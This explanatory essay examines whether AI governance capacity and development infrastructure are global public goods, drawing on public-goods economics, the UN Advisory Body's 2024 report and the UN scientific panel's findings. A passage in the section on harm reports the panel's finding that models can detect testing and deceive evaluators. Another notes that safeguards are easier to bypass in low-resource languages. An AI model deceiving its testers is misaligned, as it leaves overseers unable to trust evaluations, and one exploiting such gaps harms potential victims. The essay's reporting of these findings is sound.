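# Institutional capacity and development infrastructure as global public goods for AI

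## What a public good is, and what AI capacity and infrastructure consist of

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practicably be kept from using. Street lighting is a common example. A global public good is one whose benefits reach people in most or all countries, such as a stable climate. In 2024 several international groups applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagreed about which part of AI it should cover. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares their statements. A statement from a meeting in Venice applied the term to safety protocols and verification methods, the Manhattan Declaration to scientific knowledge about AI, and a third report to the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body took the widest view and included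 institutional capacity and development infrastructure. Roughly, institutional capacity is a state's ability to govern AI, and development infrastructure is the computing power, data, models and skills needed to build it.

Calling AI capacity and infrastructure global public goods usually leads to a case for collective provision, meaning that countries should pay for them jointly instead of leaving each government to buy its own. But economists and policy writers do not all mean the same thing by "public good".

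### Rivalry and excludability

The modern theory of public goods begins with the American economist Paul Samuelson. In 1954, he set out a theory of government spending on "collective consumption goods", which each person can consume without leaving less for anyone else (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). Economists now call such goods non-rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which any number can enjoy.

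The public finance economist Richard Musgrave added the second test, excludability, in 1959. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it, and non-excludable if doing so is impossible or costs too much. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Musgrave with first combining the two tests into a single definition, in 1969. The paper traces the two-by-two table in today's textbooks, which sorts goods into four classes, to a 1973 work by Musgrave and Musgrave.

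| Class | Rival? | Excludable? | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread | An hour of time on an AI chip |
| Club good | No | Yes | A film in a cinema | A training dataset that a company licenses to subscribers |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | No | Fish in the ocean | The bandwidth of a volunteer-run website that AI companies' crawlers scrape for text |
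| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | A method for testing models, once someone has published it |

The website is the least obvious entry. Each crawler slows the site a little for readers, and volunteers cannot easily block crawlers because they are hard to tell from people.

Both properties come in degrees and can change. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital encryption now lets a station restrict it to subscribers. Law matters as much as technology. In an example the Stanford entry takes from the economist Harold Demsetz, cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. If governments outlawed locks or stopped prosecuting theft, cars would become "non-excludable". Similarly, a company can charge for access to an AI model on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make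 the model work), it cannot take back the copies other people have downloaded.

Infrastructure is not necessarily a public good. A road's operator can exclude drivers who don't pay a toll, and congestion makes a busy road rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the habit of calling roads and the internet public goods to externalities, which are effects on people who are not party to a transaction. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door even if its owner buys no honey. Every public good has beneficial externalities, but so do many private goods. If a national computing centre helps firms that never use it, that is a reason to consider a subsidy, but it does not by itself make the centre a public good.

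### Why markets supply too little

When nobody can be excluded from a good for not paying, people have a reason not to pay. Cowen's *Public Goods* gives the example of a fireworks show worth ten dollars to each person in town. The organiser cannot charge people who watch from their windows, so the show may never happen. Economists use the term "free riding" for enjoying a shared good while leaving its cost to others. Desmarais-Tremblay finds the first clear account of it in English in a long footnote that Musgrave published in 1939. Earlier writers had treated free riders as a "pathological group", but Musgrave asked what would happen if everyone behaved this way.

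A manual for handling AI incidents sets out whom a regulator should call when a deployed system fails, what to switch off and what evidence to keep. Blomquist and colleagues count incident-response protocols among the things in AI with strong public-good characteristics, because other countries can adapt them without making them less effective. If, to use invented numbers, the manual costs 90 to write and is worth 40 to each of five countries, it is worth writing because its total value is 200. But no country pays for it alone, because it would spend 90 to gain 40.

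If all five countries share the bill, each pays 18 and comes out 22 ahead. But each would do better still by staying out while the other four pay 22.5 apiece, because it would get the full 40 for nothing. If the countries that sign up must split the cost however few they are, staying out is the better choice whatever the rest do. This is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. The two-player example in the Stanford entry is a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two neighbours. Sharing the cost would leave each neighbour 25 ahead, but they end up without a station.

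The rules for pledging can make it more likely that the manual is funded. Suppose that pledges bind only once three countries have made them. Three countries would then pay 30 each for something worth 40 to each of them, and any of the three that withdrew would lose the manual, so each has a reason to stay. The other two countries would still read it for free, which gives every government some reason to wait and hope that others pledge. One country might also fund the manual alone. If it were worth 100 to one of the five, that country would pay the full cost and the rest would benefit. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety in this way while pursuing their own interests.

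A manual is all or nothing, so comparing its total value with its cost is enough. For goods that come in larger or smaller amounts, Samuelson's 1954 rule is to supply more as long as the marginal benefits, summed over everyone who benefits, exceed the marginal cost. The right amount is reached where

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the value of one more unit to the first country, MB₂ is its value to the second, and so on, and MC is the cost of that unit. Suppose the five countries can add chapters to their manual at a cost of 15 each. The first extra chapter is worth 8 to each country, the second 5 and the third 2, so their total values across the five countries are 40, 25 and 10. The countries should add two chapters, because the third would cost more than its total value. A country deciding alone would add none, because the first chapter is worth only 8 to it and costs 15. No such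 sum is needed for a loaf of bread, because it feeds only the person who buys it.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the manual is worth to a government. If each country's share of the bill depends on the value it declares, each has a reason to declare less than 40. Within a country, the state can compel payment, which is how John Stuart Mill proposed in 1848 to fund lighthouses, but no world body can tax governments for an AI manual.

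Shared goods also differ in how contributions combine. The level of a summation good, such as cuts in emissions, is the total of all contributions. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when a disease survives in the one country that fails to control it. The level of a best-shot good, such as a scientific discovery, depends only on the largest single contribution.

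### Making a good public by decision

A second definition comes from the economist Inge Kaul, who worked on global public goods at the United Nations Development Programme. Kaul (2005) argues that goods are rarely public by nature and that their publicness is otherwise a policy choice. In *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, a summary of their 2003 book, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues include this idea in a two-level definition. A good is potentially public if it is non-rival, non-excludable or both, and actually public if it is "nonexclusive and available for all to consume". The second level includes naturally rival or excludable goods that someone has decided to open to everyone.

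Basic education is an example of a private good that policy makes public. Schools can turn pupils away and classrooms have limited seats, so schooling meets the textbook definition of a private good. Most governments still make it free, and often compulsory, because everyone gains from living among educated people. Policy can also make a public good private, as when a patent temporarily restricts the use of a piece of knowledge. National public goods can become global too. Governments harmonised and linked their postal systems so that letters could be sent around the world.

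Kaul and colleagues had a political reason for redefining the term. They argue that many textbook writers conclude that a good should be left to the market because it is rival and excludable, so that the state supplies only "market rejects". They regard the choice of what to make public as political, not technical. In a companion piece, *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, they report that readers of their earlier work most often asked who decides. They therefore propose also checking who had a say in the decision about any public good and how fairly its benefits are distributed, though neither check is part of the definition.

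This approach fits how governments behave, but it can hide the cost of supplying enough of a good for everyone. Declaring a good open does not make it non-rival. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that states often provide so much schooling that pupils need not compete for it. A computing centre open to every researcher in the world would be public in the same sense only if somebody kept buying enough chips. Otherwise it would become a common-pool resource, with long waits for access. Musgrave classed such cases as merit wants, which are needs that a community considers too important to leave to the market, even where the goods that meet them are rival and excludable. School lunches and housing for the poor were among the first examples.

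Much of the dispute about whether AI is a public good comes from differing definitions. An economist may call computing power a private good because two people can't use the same hour of processor time, while a diplomat who agrees on all the facts may call it a public good as a proposal about who should have access. A third term, "digital public good", is a status for openly licensed software, data and models that meet a published standard. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether AI systems can qualify depends on which concept of "public good" is used. Philosophers have still more definitions. The *Encyclopedia of Ethics* entry "Public Goods" (2001) lists seven features and observes that rival definitions usually draw on some subset of them.

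### The parts of capacity and infrastructure

Institutional capacity is what a state needs in order to understand, test, regulate and use AI. It consists of:

- staff, such as engineers in a ministry who can read a model's test results;
- skills, and the training that keeps them current;
- laws, for instance one that lets a regulator demand documents or halt a deployment;
- budgets that last longer than a pilot project;
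- procedures for buying systems, auditing them, responding to incidents and coordinating with other governments.

Development infrastructure is what people need in order to build AI systems or adapt existing ones:

- compute, the processing power for training and running models, usually counted in chip-hours;
- energy and connectivity, without which the chips are useless;
- data, including text and speech in the languages people actually use;
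- models that others can reuse, so that a team need not start from nothing;
- software tools for training, adapting and testing models;
- technical training for the people who do the work.

These lists vary by source. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) lists compute, data and algorithms. Outcome 3 in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is fair access to compute, data, skills and "innovation capacity", to be achieved partly through regional hubs and multilingual datasets. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) separates foundations (compute, datasets, models, digital literacy and skills) from enablers (national strategies and international cooperation). All three include compute and data. Skills appear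 under both headings above because a trained engineer may build models for a start-up one year and inspect them for a regulator the next.

The parts also depend on each other. Stinckwich and colleagues warn that without shared compute and the local ability to evaluate systems, open release can deepen a country's dependence on foreign technology. A country can also have one kind of capacity without the other. For example, it may have a large data centre but no official able to test what runs in it, or a competent regulator that oversees only imported systems.

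For nearly every item on the two lists, the resource is distinct from the benefit it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the idea of a steam engine, which any number of people can use at once, from particular steam engines, which are rival and excludable. Blomquist and colleagues reason similarly about AI: safer systems may benefit everybody, while the expertise and institutions that make them safer can be scarce and closed to outsiders. An inspector auditing a hospital's diagnostic software in Nairobi cannot audit another hospital's in Lagos the same afternoon. But the regulator in Lagos can copy the inspector's method, and if the inspector finds a fault in software that hospitals use worldwide, patients in countries that paid nothing for the audit will be safer too.

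## What the UN's 2024 advisory report proposed and how it was read

Blomquist and colleagues attribute the widest use of "global public good" in AI to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report is the work of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. According to the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, the Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, and its recommendations inspired the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024. The members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but they served in a personal capacity and published the report as a majority consensus, so it binds no government.

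Three of the seven recommendations concern capacity and infrastructure: a capacity development network, a global fund for AI and a global AI data framework. The rest are a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

### The network, the fund and the data framework

The Advisory Body argues that a country's share in the benefits of AI depends largely on talent, compute and data. According to its United Nations report, none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, and only one African country had any in the top 300. The Advisory Body concedes that these counts are a rough proxy for AI compute, because most such clusters lack the graphics chips that AI training needs. It also reports that about a dozen organisations, all but two of them in North America, accounted for around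 half of the leading health care datasets.

The capacity development network would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with one or two in every region. The centres would teach public officials to govern AI. They would also offer trainers, compute and training data to researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems. The Advisory Body models the network on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but would spread it over many sites. Expensive machines often sit idle, so centres could book time on each other's. The Advisory Body admits that sharing is awkward in practice, because hardware differs from site to site and urgent jobs such as weather forecasting must take priority.

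The global fund would pay for much of this. Governments and companies would give it money or contributions in kind, such as computer time, and it would have an independent board. The United Nations report lists what the fund would support, mostly with a view to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as hunger and health:

- shared computing for developers whose countries lack it and cannot afford to buy it;
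- benchmarks, testing tools and "sandboxes", which are controlled environments for trying out systems;
- solutions for governance, safety and interoperability that work in any country;
- datasets, and research on combining data and models;
- a repository of AI models and curated datasets.

The global AI data framework would set common definitions, standards for recording where training data came from and how developers may use it, and templates for sharing data across borders through arrangements such as data trusts and marketplaces for anonymised data. In a data trust, people or organisations put trustees in charge of access to their data but set the terms themselves and keep their legal rights. The framework would create no new data rights, and the Advisory Body expected it to produce model contracts, not necessarily binding law. The Advisory Body feared that without common rules, jurisdictions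 would compete by loosening their requirements on access and use.

Suppose a team in Malawi wants a model that can answer farmers' questions in Chichewa. It could take an open model from the fund's repository, get recordings of Chichewa speech through a data trust and book time at a regional centre to adapt the model. The centre would help test the adapted model for safety and might charge a modest fee towards its running costs. The Malawian team is invented, but the Advisory Body mentions both the fees and the training of farmers in their own language.

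### The reasons for the fund, and its limit

The United Nations report states three purposes for the fund. One is to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that countries unable to get compute, data, models or training by other means would have at least some of each. This minimum would be enough for a country to understand what AI could do for its development, adapt and build models for local needs, and join international projects.

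The other two purposes concern relations between governments. The Advisory Body expects that working together on capacity will create "habits of cooperation" and reduce geopolitical competition. It also expects the fund to give countries with different regulations a reason to agree on common templates for governing data, models and applications. It offers little evidence for these predictions. Later in the report, it recalls that an early idea of pooling nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes "did not work out as planned".

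The Advisory Body also calls levelling the playing field partly "a question of fairness" and says advanced economies have a duty to help. It adds that these economies would gain from a broader digital economy and from flows of talent and data. It also says that wider access to the means of building AI would address worries about the power of a few technology companies.

The Advisory Body also compares the fund with international help on climate change. The costs of cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world fall unevenly, and poorer countries need assistance to join the common effort. The comparison fits some kinds of spending better than others. A rich country that pays for a solar plant in a poorer one shares the benefit, because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, but a sea wall mostly protects the coast it stands on. The Advisory Body does not discuss which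 of these a shared computing centre resembles. Its closest argument is that the fund could build security and safety testing into the facilities it pays for, that good practice would then spread among their users, and that everyone benefits when good governance spreads.

The Advisory Body does not intend the fund to guarantee access to compute that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire", and remarks that the answer "may not always be more compute". A fund of this kind could buy little at the frontier, judging by the Advisory Body's own figures. One company in the global South had spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a single language model. That is a fifth of $350 million, the low end of the Advisory Body's estimate of annual funding needs for AI capacity. The Advisory Body therefore suggests a minimum shared facility for training small and medium-sized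 models. A country that depended on it could adapt existing models to its own needs, but could not expect to train one that rivalled those of the leading companies.

### How outside analysts read the report

A week after the report came out, Timcke (2024), in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, treated it as a matter of fairness between rich and poor, without drawing on the idea of public goods. Timcke, a researcher at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, borrows a problem from the philosophers Thomas Nagel and G.A. Cohen: there may be a wide gap between the largest sacrifice the rich cannot reasonably refuse and the smallest one the poor cannot reasonably demand, and within it neither side has to give way. Timcke complains that the Advisory Body draws attention away from where data centres stand, which laws govern them and who controls them,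 and that redistribution remains "a distant consideration".

Public goods are central to the reading of the UN report that Blomquist and colleagues published in March 2025. The sixteen came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Beijing-based enterprise Concordia AI and several other organisations. They say the UN framework treats institutional capacity and development infrastructure, like safety and science, as "fundamental public goods requiring collective action". In an appendix, they again describe it as framing various things as public goods, "from knowledge to infrastructure".

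Blomquist and colleagues compared this with rival views in a table of seven ways to apply the idea of a global public good to AI. A shortened version appears below.

| Framing | Core good | What people would be free from | Tools for providing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Safe and controllable AI systems | Catastrophic failures | Safety assessments, emergency response |
| Scientific understanding | Shared knowledge of what AI can do and its risks | Isolated research | Research networks, open science platforms |
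| Governance capabilities | Effective systems for governing AI | Regulatory gaps | Policy coordination, governance standards |
| Development infrastructure | Equitable capacity to develop AI | Digital divides | Capacity-building networks, platforms for sharing resources |
| Human agency | Human autonomy and dignity | Automated oppression | Human oversight, protection of rights |
| Safety knowledge commons | Collective expertise in AI safety | Gaps in knowledge | Repositories of best practice |
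| Beneficial AI systems | AI that serves humanity's interests | Harmful applications | Public-interest AI, sharing of benefits |

The top four rows correspond, in order, to the Venice statement, the Manhattan Declaration, a report released in Shanghai and the UN report. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on the draft paper suggested the other three. Blomquist and colleagues do not choose between the seven and note that effective governance may need several at once.

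The full table also has columns for why each good is non-rival and why it is non-excludable. The entries for development infrastructure are hard to reconcile with the textbook tests. The rivalry entry is "Infrastructure benefits multiply with use". That is true of a telephone network, which becomes more useful as more people join, but not of processor time. The excludability entry, "Development resources openly accessible", describes what a successful policy would achieve, but a country can still deny others access to its data centre. These entries make more sense under Kaul's definition, by which a decision can make a good public. Later in the paper, Blomquist and colleagues themselves call compute, research funding and specialised talent "both rivalrous and excludable", at least as resources for safety work.

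They also sort the public goods of AI into three layers. The technical layer consists of the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, which they compare to clean air, and shareable tools for testing those systems. People have to make and maintain these goods, unlike clean air. Methods that make a system safer often make it more capable too, so competing states may refuse to share them.

The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding of AI and the ability to govern it. Blomquist and colleagues are unsure whether these are public goods themselves or means of supplying another public good, AI safety. Medical knowledge is similarly a means to public health. This knowledge about AI becomes more valuable as more people take part, but the expertise to use it is concentrated in a few regions and institutions.

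The institutional layer includes governance frameworks and "capacity development infrastructure", which apparently means the programmes and organisations that build skills. It also includes the incident-response protocols that countries can copy from each other. Blomquist and colleagues concede that the staff and institutions needed to carry out these protocols may be rival and, for a time, excludable.

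Compute does not clearly fit in any of the layers. The table gives development infrastructure its own row, but the infrastructure in the institutional layer is for developing capacity, and the technical layer is about how safely systems behave. The paper therefore gives less support to the view that data centres are public goods than its one-line summary of the UN report suggests.

### Where the words "public good" appear

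The United Nations report uses the phrase "public good" five times, counting one plural, but never for capacity or compute. The Advisory Body argues that pooling scientific knowledge about AI is most efficient at the global level, where it allows "joint investment in a global public good" (paragraph xxii of the executive summary, repeated almost word for word in paragraph 90 of the main text). The good here is the knowledge that the proposed scientific panel would gather and publish, chiefly in an annual survey of AI's capabilities and risks. A published survey meets both textbook tests for a public good because it is non-rival and non-excludable.

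Paragraph 80 is easier to misunderstand because it is about infrastructure and talent. The Advisory Body regrets there that countries lack what they need to harness AI's benefits "for the public good". In paragraph 97, it hopes for more research in public institutions with the same aim. In both paragraphs, "the public good" has its everyday sense of the general welfare, and infrastructure is a means to it. The plural "public goods" appears in a chart of UN documents on AI, in the name of a technical standard for digital public goods.

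The Advisory Body uses different terms for capacity and compute, calling for "a set of shared resources", including open models, so that all member states can take part in AI. One heading refers to "a core public international AI capacity for common benefit". On training data, the Advisory Body argues that "only global collective action" can raise standards everywhere. This language could describe a public good, but it could also describe a jointly owned resource that only members can use, such as a shared telescope.

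The appendix in which Blomquist and colleagues set out the four statements supports this. To show how the UN report uses the term, they quote only its sentence about scientific knowledge. Applying the term to capacity and infrastructure is their interpretation.

This reading has some basis in the text. The Advisory Body writes that the development of AI "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone". It wants the fund to pay for high-quality datasets where "the commercial incentive is absent", which is close to the standard argument that markets supply too few public goods. But the fund's design weakens this reading, because users of the shared computing would pay fees and the help would go to countries that cannot get it by other means. Even under Kaul's definition, then, time on the fund's machines would be closer to a scholarship, which goes to selected recipients, than to free schooling,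 which is open to all.

### What changes if the label belongs to the interpreters

The report proposes a fund to help pay for shared compute, but the proposal has the authority of an expert group, not of the UN's member states. The report cannot be cited as UN authority for calling compute a global public good.

The distinction also affects which objections count against the fund. If processor time is rival and excludable, it is not a public good, but that does not refute the Advisory Body's case, which rests on fairness, cooperation between governments and common templates for regulation. A critic of the fund has to answer those arguments. Anyone who keeps the public good label has to defend it with other arguments, because the Advisory Body's reasons would justify aid even if AI capacity benefited nobody outside the country that received it.

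The two justifications also lead to different budgets. Under Samuelson's rule, the amount of a public good to provide depends on its combined value to all countries, while under a floor it depends on what the worst-equipped countries lack, whether or not other countries gain.

The public-good and floor arguments also lead to different spending. A method for testing models that every regulator can copy is a strong candidate for funding on public-good grounds, even if a rich country develops it and gets most of the grant. If the aim is to provide a floor, chips for a country that has none are a strong candidate, even if only that country benefits. The United Nations report lists both kinds of spending for the fund but does not rank them. The Advisory Body left the priorities to its proposed AI office, which would publish a list of investment areas each year.

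## The case for institutional capacity

The Advisory Body defended its fund mainly on grounds of fairness and cooperation between governments, though Blomquist and colleagues read its report as treating institutional capacity as a public good. *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a working report by Wang, Jia, Zhao and other Chinese researchers, had already made a similar argument about the ability to govern AI. They presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, two months before the UN report came out.

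As Blomquist and colleagues describe it, the Shanghai report treats safety as one part of governing AI, alongside reliability and fairness, and identifies governance capability as the good that countries should share. The comparison is with nuclear safety and aviation, where countries can use shared frameworks to coordinate and learn from each other's policies without leaving less for others. Wang and colleagues also stress practical implementation and regard balanced development as important for lasting governance. Jia and Zhao apparently also co-wrote the paper by Blomquist and colleagues, so its description of the report is probably fair.

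Treating governance as the global public good lets more countries contribute. The Venice statement concerns protocols for advanced AI, and only a few countries have the laboratories needed to write them. But any government that regulates a chatbot in its hospitals learns something that another government could use. The idea also fitted Chinese diplomacy. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on AI capacity-building, with support from more than 140 countries. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), a Chinese policy essay, cites the resolution and argues that no country can manage AI safety in isolation. This claim needs some defense, since most regulation is national and most regulators answer only to their own government.

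### Copying what regulators learn

A regulator that wants to know whether a medical chatbot recognises emergencies can write several hundred descriptions of patients, ask doctors to mark which patients need an ambulance, and set a pass mark. The resulting test fits in a file, and a regulator abroad can use it too without any loss to the regulator that wrote it.

The savings can be large. Suppose the test costs 100 to develop and 10 to adapt and run in each country. Ten countries working separately would spend 1,100 in total. If one of them develops the test and all ten run it, they would spend 200.

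Singapore has done something like this with AI Verify, an open-source testing toolkit. At a forum during the Shanghai conference, the country's chief AI officer, Ruimin He, explained how Singapore had shared the toolkit with industry, according to the host, Concordia AI. Wei Kai, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, argued at the same forum that third-party testers provide a public good because they can lower the industry's safety costs. Their tools and published findings are public goods, but their time is rival, since hours spent testing one system cannot be spent on another.

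Know-how that one country paid for has spread to others before. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the United States improved its safety rules, and the lessons later informed international standards. Blomquist and colleagues find a similar pattern in aviation and food safety, and suggest that national AI rules could become building blocks for international ones in the same way.

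Each country still has to spend the 10 on adapting and running the test. A country with nobody to do that work gets nothing from the file, even if it is freely shared. So the argument from copying supports a minimum of capacity in every country as well as sharing.

It also assumes that regulators have something worth copying. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July. According to The Next Web (2026), the panel noted that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist, but that they are inconsistent and hardly anyone has tested whether they work. Governments that copy an untested rule also copy any mistakes in it. Governments don't know which rules work, and a country can add to that knowledge only by applying a rule,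 measuring the result and publishing it.

Some tests lose value once they are public, because developers can train models on the questions and a high score then means little. According to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*, the panel found that evaluators increasingly keep their datasets for frontier models private because the models score almost perfectly on more and more standard tests. The method for building a test is still non-rival, but the questions may have to circulate only among regulators, which would make them closer to a club good.

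### Harm that starts where nobody is checking

A state that cannot test or regulate AI mostly endangers its own citizens. It can endanger others as well, because people all over the world use the same models.

In some low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text to train on, users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily than in English. The UN's scientific panel reports this in its November 2026 brief on capacity-building, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. The panel is concerned that AI may not serve all populations equally, but the weakness also matters to people who don't speak these languages. A criminal can use translation software to seek a model's help with an attack in a language they don't speak, and the victim may live on another continent. Native speakers are best placed to find such gaps, but many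 live in countries whose governments can pay for little testing. If they find and report a gap, the developer can repair the model for everyone.

Businesses can also choose where to operate. A company selling voice-cloning tools to fraudsters would have reason to base itself in a country where no official can inspect its servers or order it to stop, even though the victims would mostly be in other countries. Preventing harms like this depends heavily on the least capable regulator, as disease control depends heavily on the worst-defended border.

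Preventing other harms depends much more on a few well-equipped states. The leading developers are in a small number of countries, and a failure of oversight there would reach further than a failure in a country that only imports AI. The shortage of capacity extends to these countries. According to the panel's July report, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, according to the panel, as quoted by Citizen Digital. The panel also found that models can detect when they are being tested and can deceive the testers. Some of the most valuable spending to protect people in other countries might therefore be on inspectors in the rich countries where AI is developed.

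### Rules that states can carry out

International rules depend on governments that can apply them. If a treaty obliged countries to report serious AI incidents within a month, each government would need a law that makes companies disclose failures, an office to receive the reports, and staff who can tell a dangerous fault from an ordinary bug. A country with none of these would report nothing, and the treaty's secretariat would not know whether the country had no incidents or had not looked for them.

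At the Shanghai forum, Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommended agreeing on international safety standards and adding a reporting regime to encourage countries to adopt them, according to Concordia AI. The regime's records would be least reliable for the countries with the weakest regulators.

Capacity also matters before there is a treaty to comply with. If negotiators propose that only models above a certain size need testing, a delegation without technical advisers has to rely on others to judge whether the threshold is sensible. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that mainly use it has left cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers.

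The scientific panel is partly a remedy for this. The United Nations expects the panel's assessments to level "the information playing field" by giving every member state access to the same analysis. A delegate can learn from an assessment what researchers know about a risk, but not what a rule would cost to enforce at home.

Some international rules could work before every state has this capacity. An agreement on training the most powerful models, for example, could be limited to the handful of countries where such training takes place. Trager also noted that not every area of AI governance needs to be international. The argument applies better to rules that depend on what happens where people use AI, such as incident reporting, than to rules about how a few companies build it.

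### Measuring the shortfall

The best-known figure comes from the UN Advisory Body, which examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and reported that, in 2024, 118 countries were party to none of them and seven were party to all. The sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which reached far more countries. The Advisory Body presented the count as evidence about representation. It is weaker evidence of competence, because a country may be missing from a declaration because nobody invited it, and signing one takes much less skill than auditing a hospital's software.

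In the same year, 59 per cent of UN member states had no national AI strategy. Among the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most economically vulnerable states, the share was 84 per cent. Having a strategy is an imperfect measure of institutional capacity, because consultants can write one that no ministry funds, and a country without one may still have a capable data protection authority.

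*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites OECD data on the use of AI in the public sector. Of the OECD's member countries, which are mostly rich, 83 per cent have bodies responsible for governing that use. Only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before an agency deploys a system, although this is one of the most basic rules such a body could enforce. Counting institutions can therefore make capacity look better than it is.

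### What the UN panel found about capacity

The scientific panel addressed the problem of measurement in a brief it published just before a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026. The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Much of the brief covers the options for countries that will never build a frontier model, which can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. Whichever they choose, the results depend on data, suitable compute, skills, workflows and institutions, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

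The panel warns against judging a country by its compute, its models or the number of people it has trained, which the UN Innovation Network says "tell only part of the story". Expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI also determine whether a country benefits. Boechat reports, for example, that Morocco aims to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030. It could reach that target and still have no official who can decide whether an automated benefits system is fit to use. The number of systems a government has tested and then refused to buy might be a better measure.

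The panel's most concrete findings about institutions concern testing in local languages. AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, so a health ministry can learn little from a good English score about how a chatbot will respond to patients who write in Wolof. The panel points to evaluation sets developed with native speakers, which let countries check a system in their own language and setting. According to Boechat, the panel also advises governments to include dialects and to test systems before using them in public services. A government agency that tests only in standard Arabic could miss failures in Darija, the Arabic that most Moroccans speak at home.

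Regulators cannot always copy each other's tests, even when the files are free. A test for a French chatbot is of limited use for one in Wolof. Neighbouring countries can still share a good deal. A Swahili test set from Kenya would be useful in Tanzania with a little editing, and any developer could use it to improve a model.

The panel also found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment a country can make, yet attract the least money, according to Xinhua. Public goods are expected to be underfunded in this way, but the finding doesn't prove that free riding is the cause. Governments may prefer to spend on things they can show to voters, such as a data centre.

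### Should each state pay for its own?

Most of the panel's reasons for building capacity are about benefits to the country that builds it. A state that can evaluate AI buys better software, protects its own patients and pursues its own development goals. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made the same point in a United Nations release, saying, "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." A sceptic could reply that each government should therefore pay for its own regulators, as it pays for its own police.

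The sceptic has some historical support. The United States improved nuclear safety after Three Mile Island for its own reasons, not to benefit the world. Blomquist and colleagues add that starting with national rules keeps responsibility clear, whereas calling a problem global from the outset can dilute it.

A single institution can produce both private and shared benefits. Suppose a team of testers costs 10 a year. Its work is worth 7 to its own country and 6 to all other countries together, because they use its tests and hear about the faults it finds. The total value of 13 exceeds the cost, but a government that counts only its own 7 will not pay 10. If the other countries contribute 4, the home government pays 6 for something worth 7, and the others pay 4 for something worth 6. Any contribution between 3 and 6 would leave both sides better off.

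If the team were worth 12 to its own country, more than its cost of 10, the government would have reason to hire it without help, and the public-good case for a subsidy would disappear. A very poor government might value the team at 12 and still be unable to raise the 10. That is a good reason for a loan or aid, but it belongs to the fairness argument.

Much therefore depends on how large the spillover (the 6) is, and the evidence on that is thin. The Shanghai report's analogies with aviation and nuclear safety make spillovers plausible but don't measure them. Spillovers surely differ by task. A unit that finds security flaws in a widely used model helps people everywhere, while an office that writes purchasing rules for one country's schools helps few people outside it. Donors can also increase the spillover by attaching conditions, such as requiring a testing team to publish its methods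 and warn other regulators about faults.

### Shared evaluation and training

This reasoning best supports proposals for things that many regulators would use. Common definitions are among the cheapest to produce. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called at the Shanghai meeting for a shared vocabulary covering terms such as "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). If one laboratory spends an afternoon on red-teaming and another spends two months, their reports may look alike but describe very different amounts of testing. According to Concordia AI, the Singaporean official wanted countries to go further and make their safety-testing standards interoperable. A small country could then accept a test that another had run and save its own staff for whatever is particular to its language or laws.

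UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, proposes that developers explain in detail how their systems work and that impact assessments continue throughout a system's life. Once countries share standards, certification could move from voluntary to mandatory reporting, with someone to oversee compliance. But if certificates became compulsory before poorer countries had anyone qualified to issue them, their start-ups would have to pay foreign inspectors or stay out of the market.

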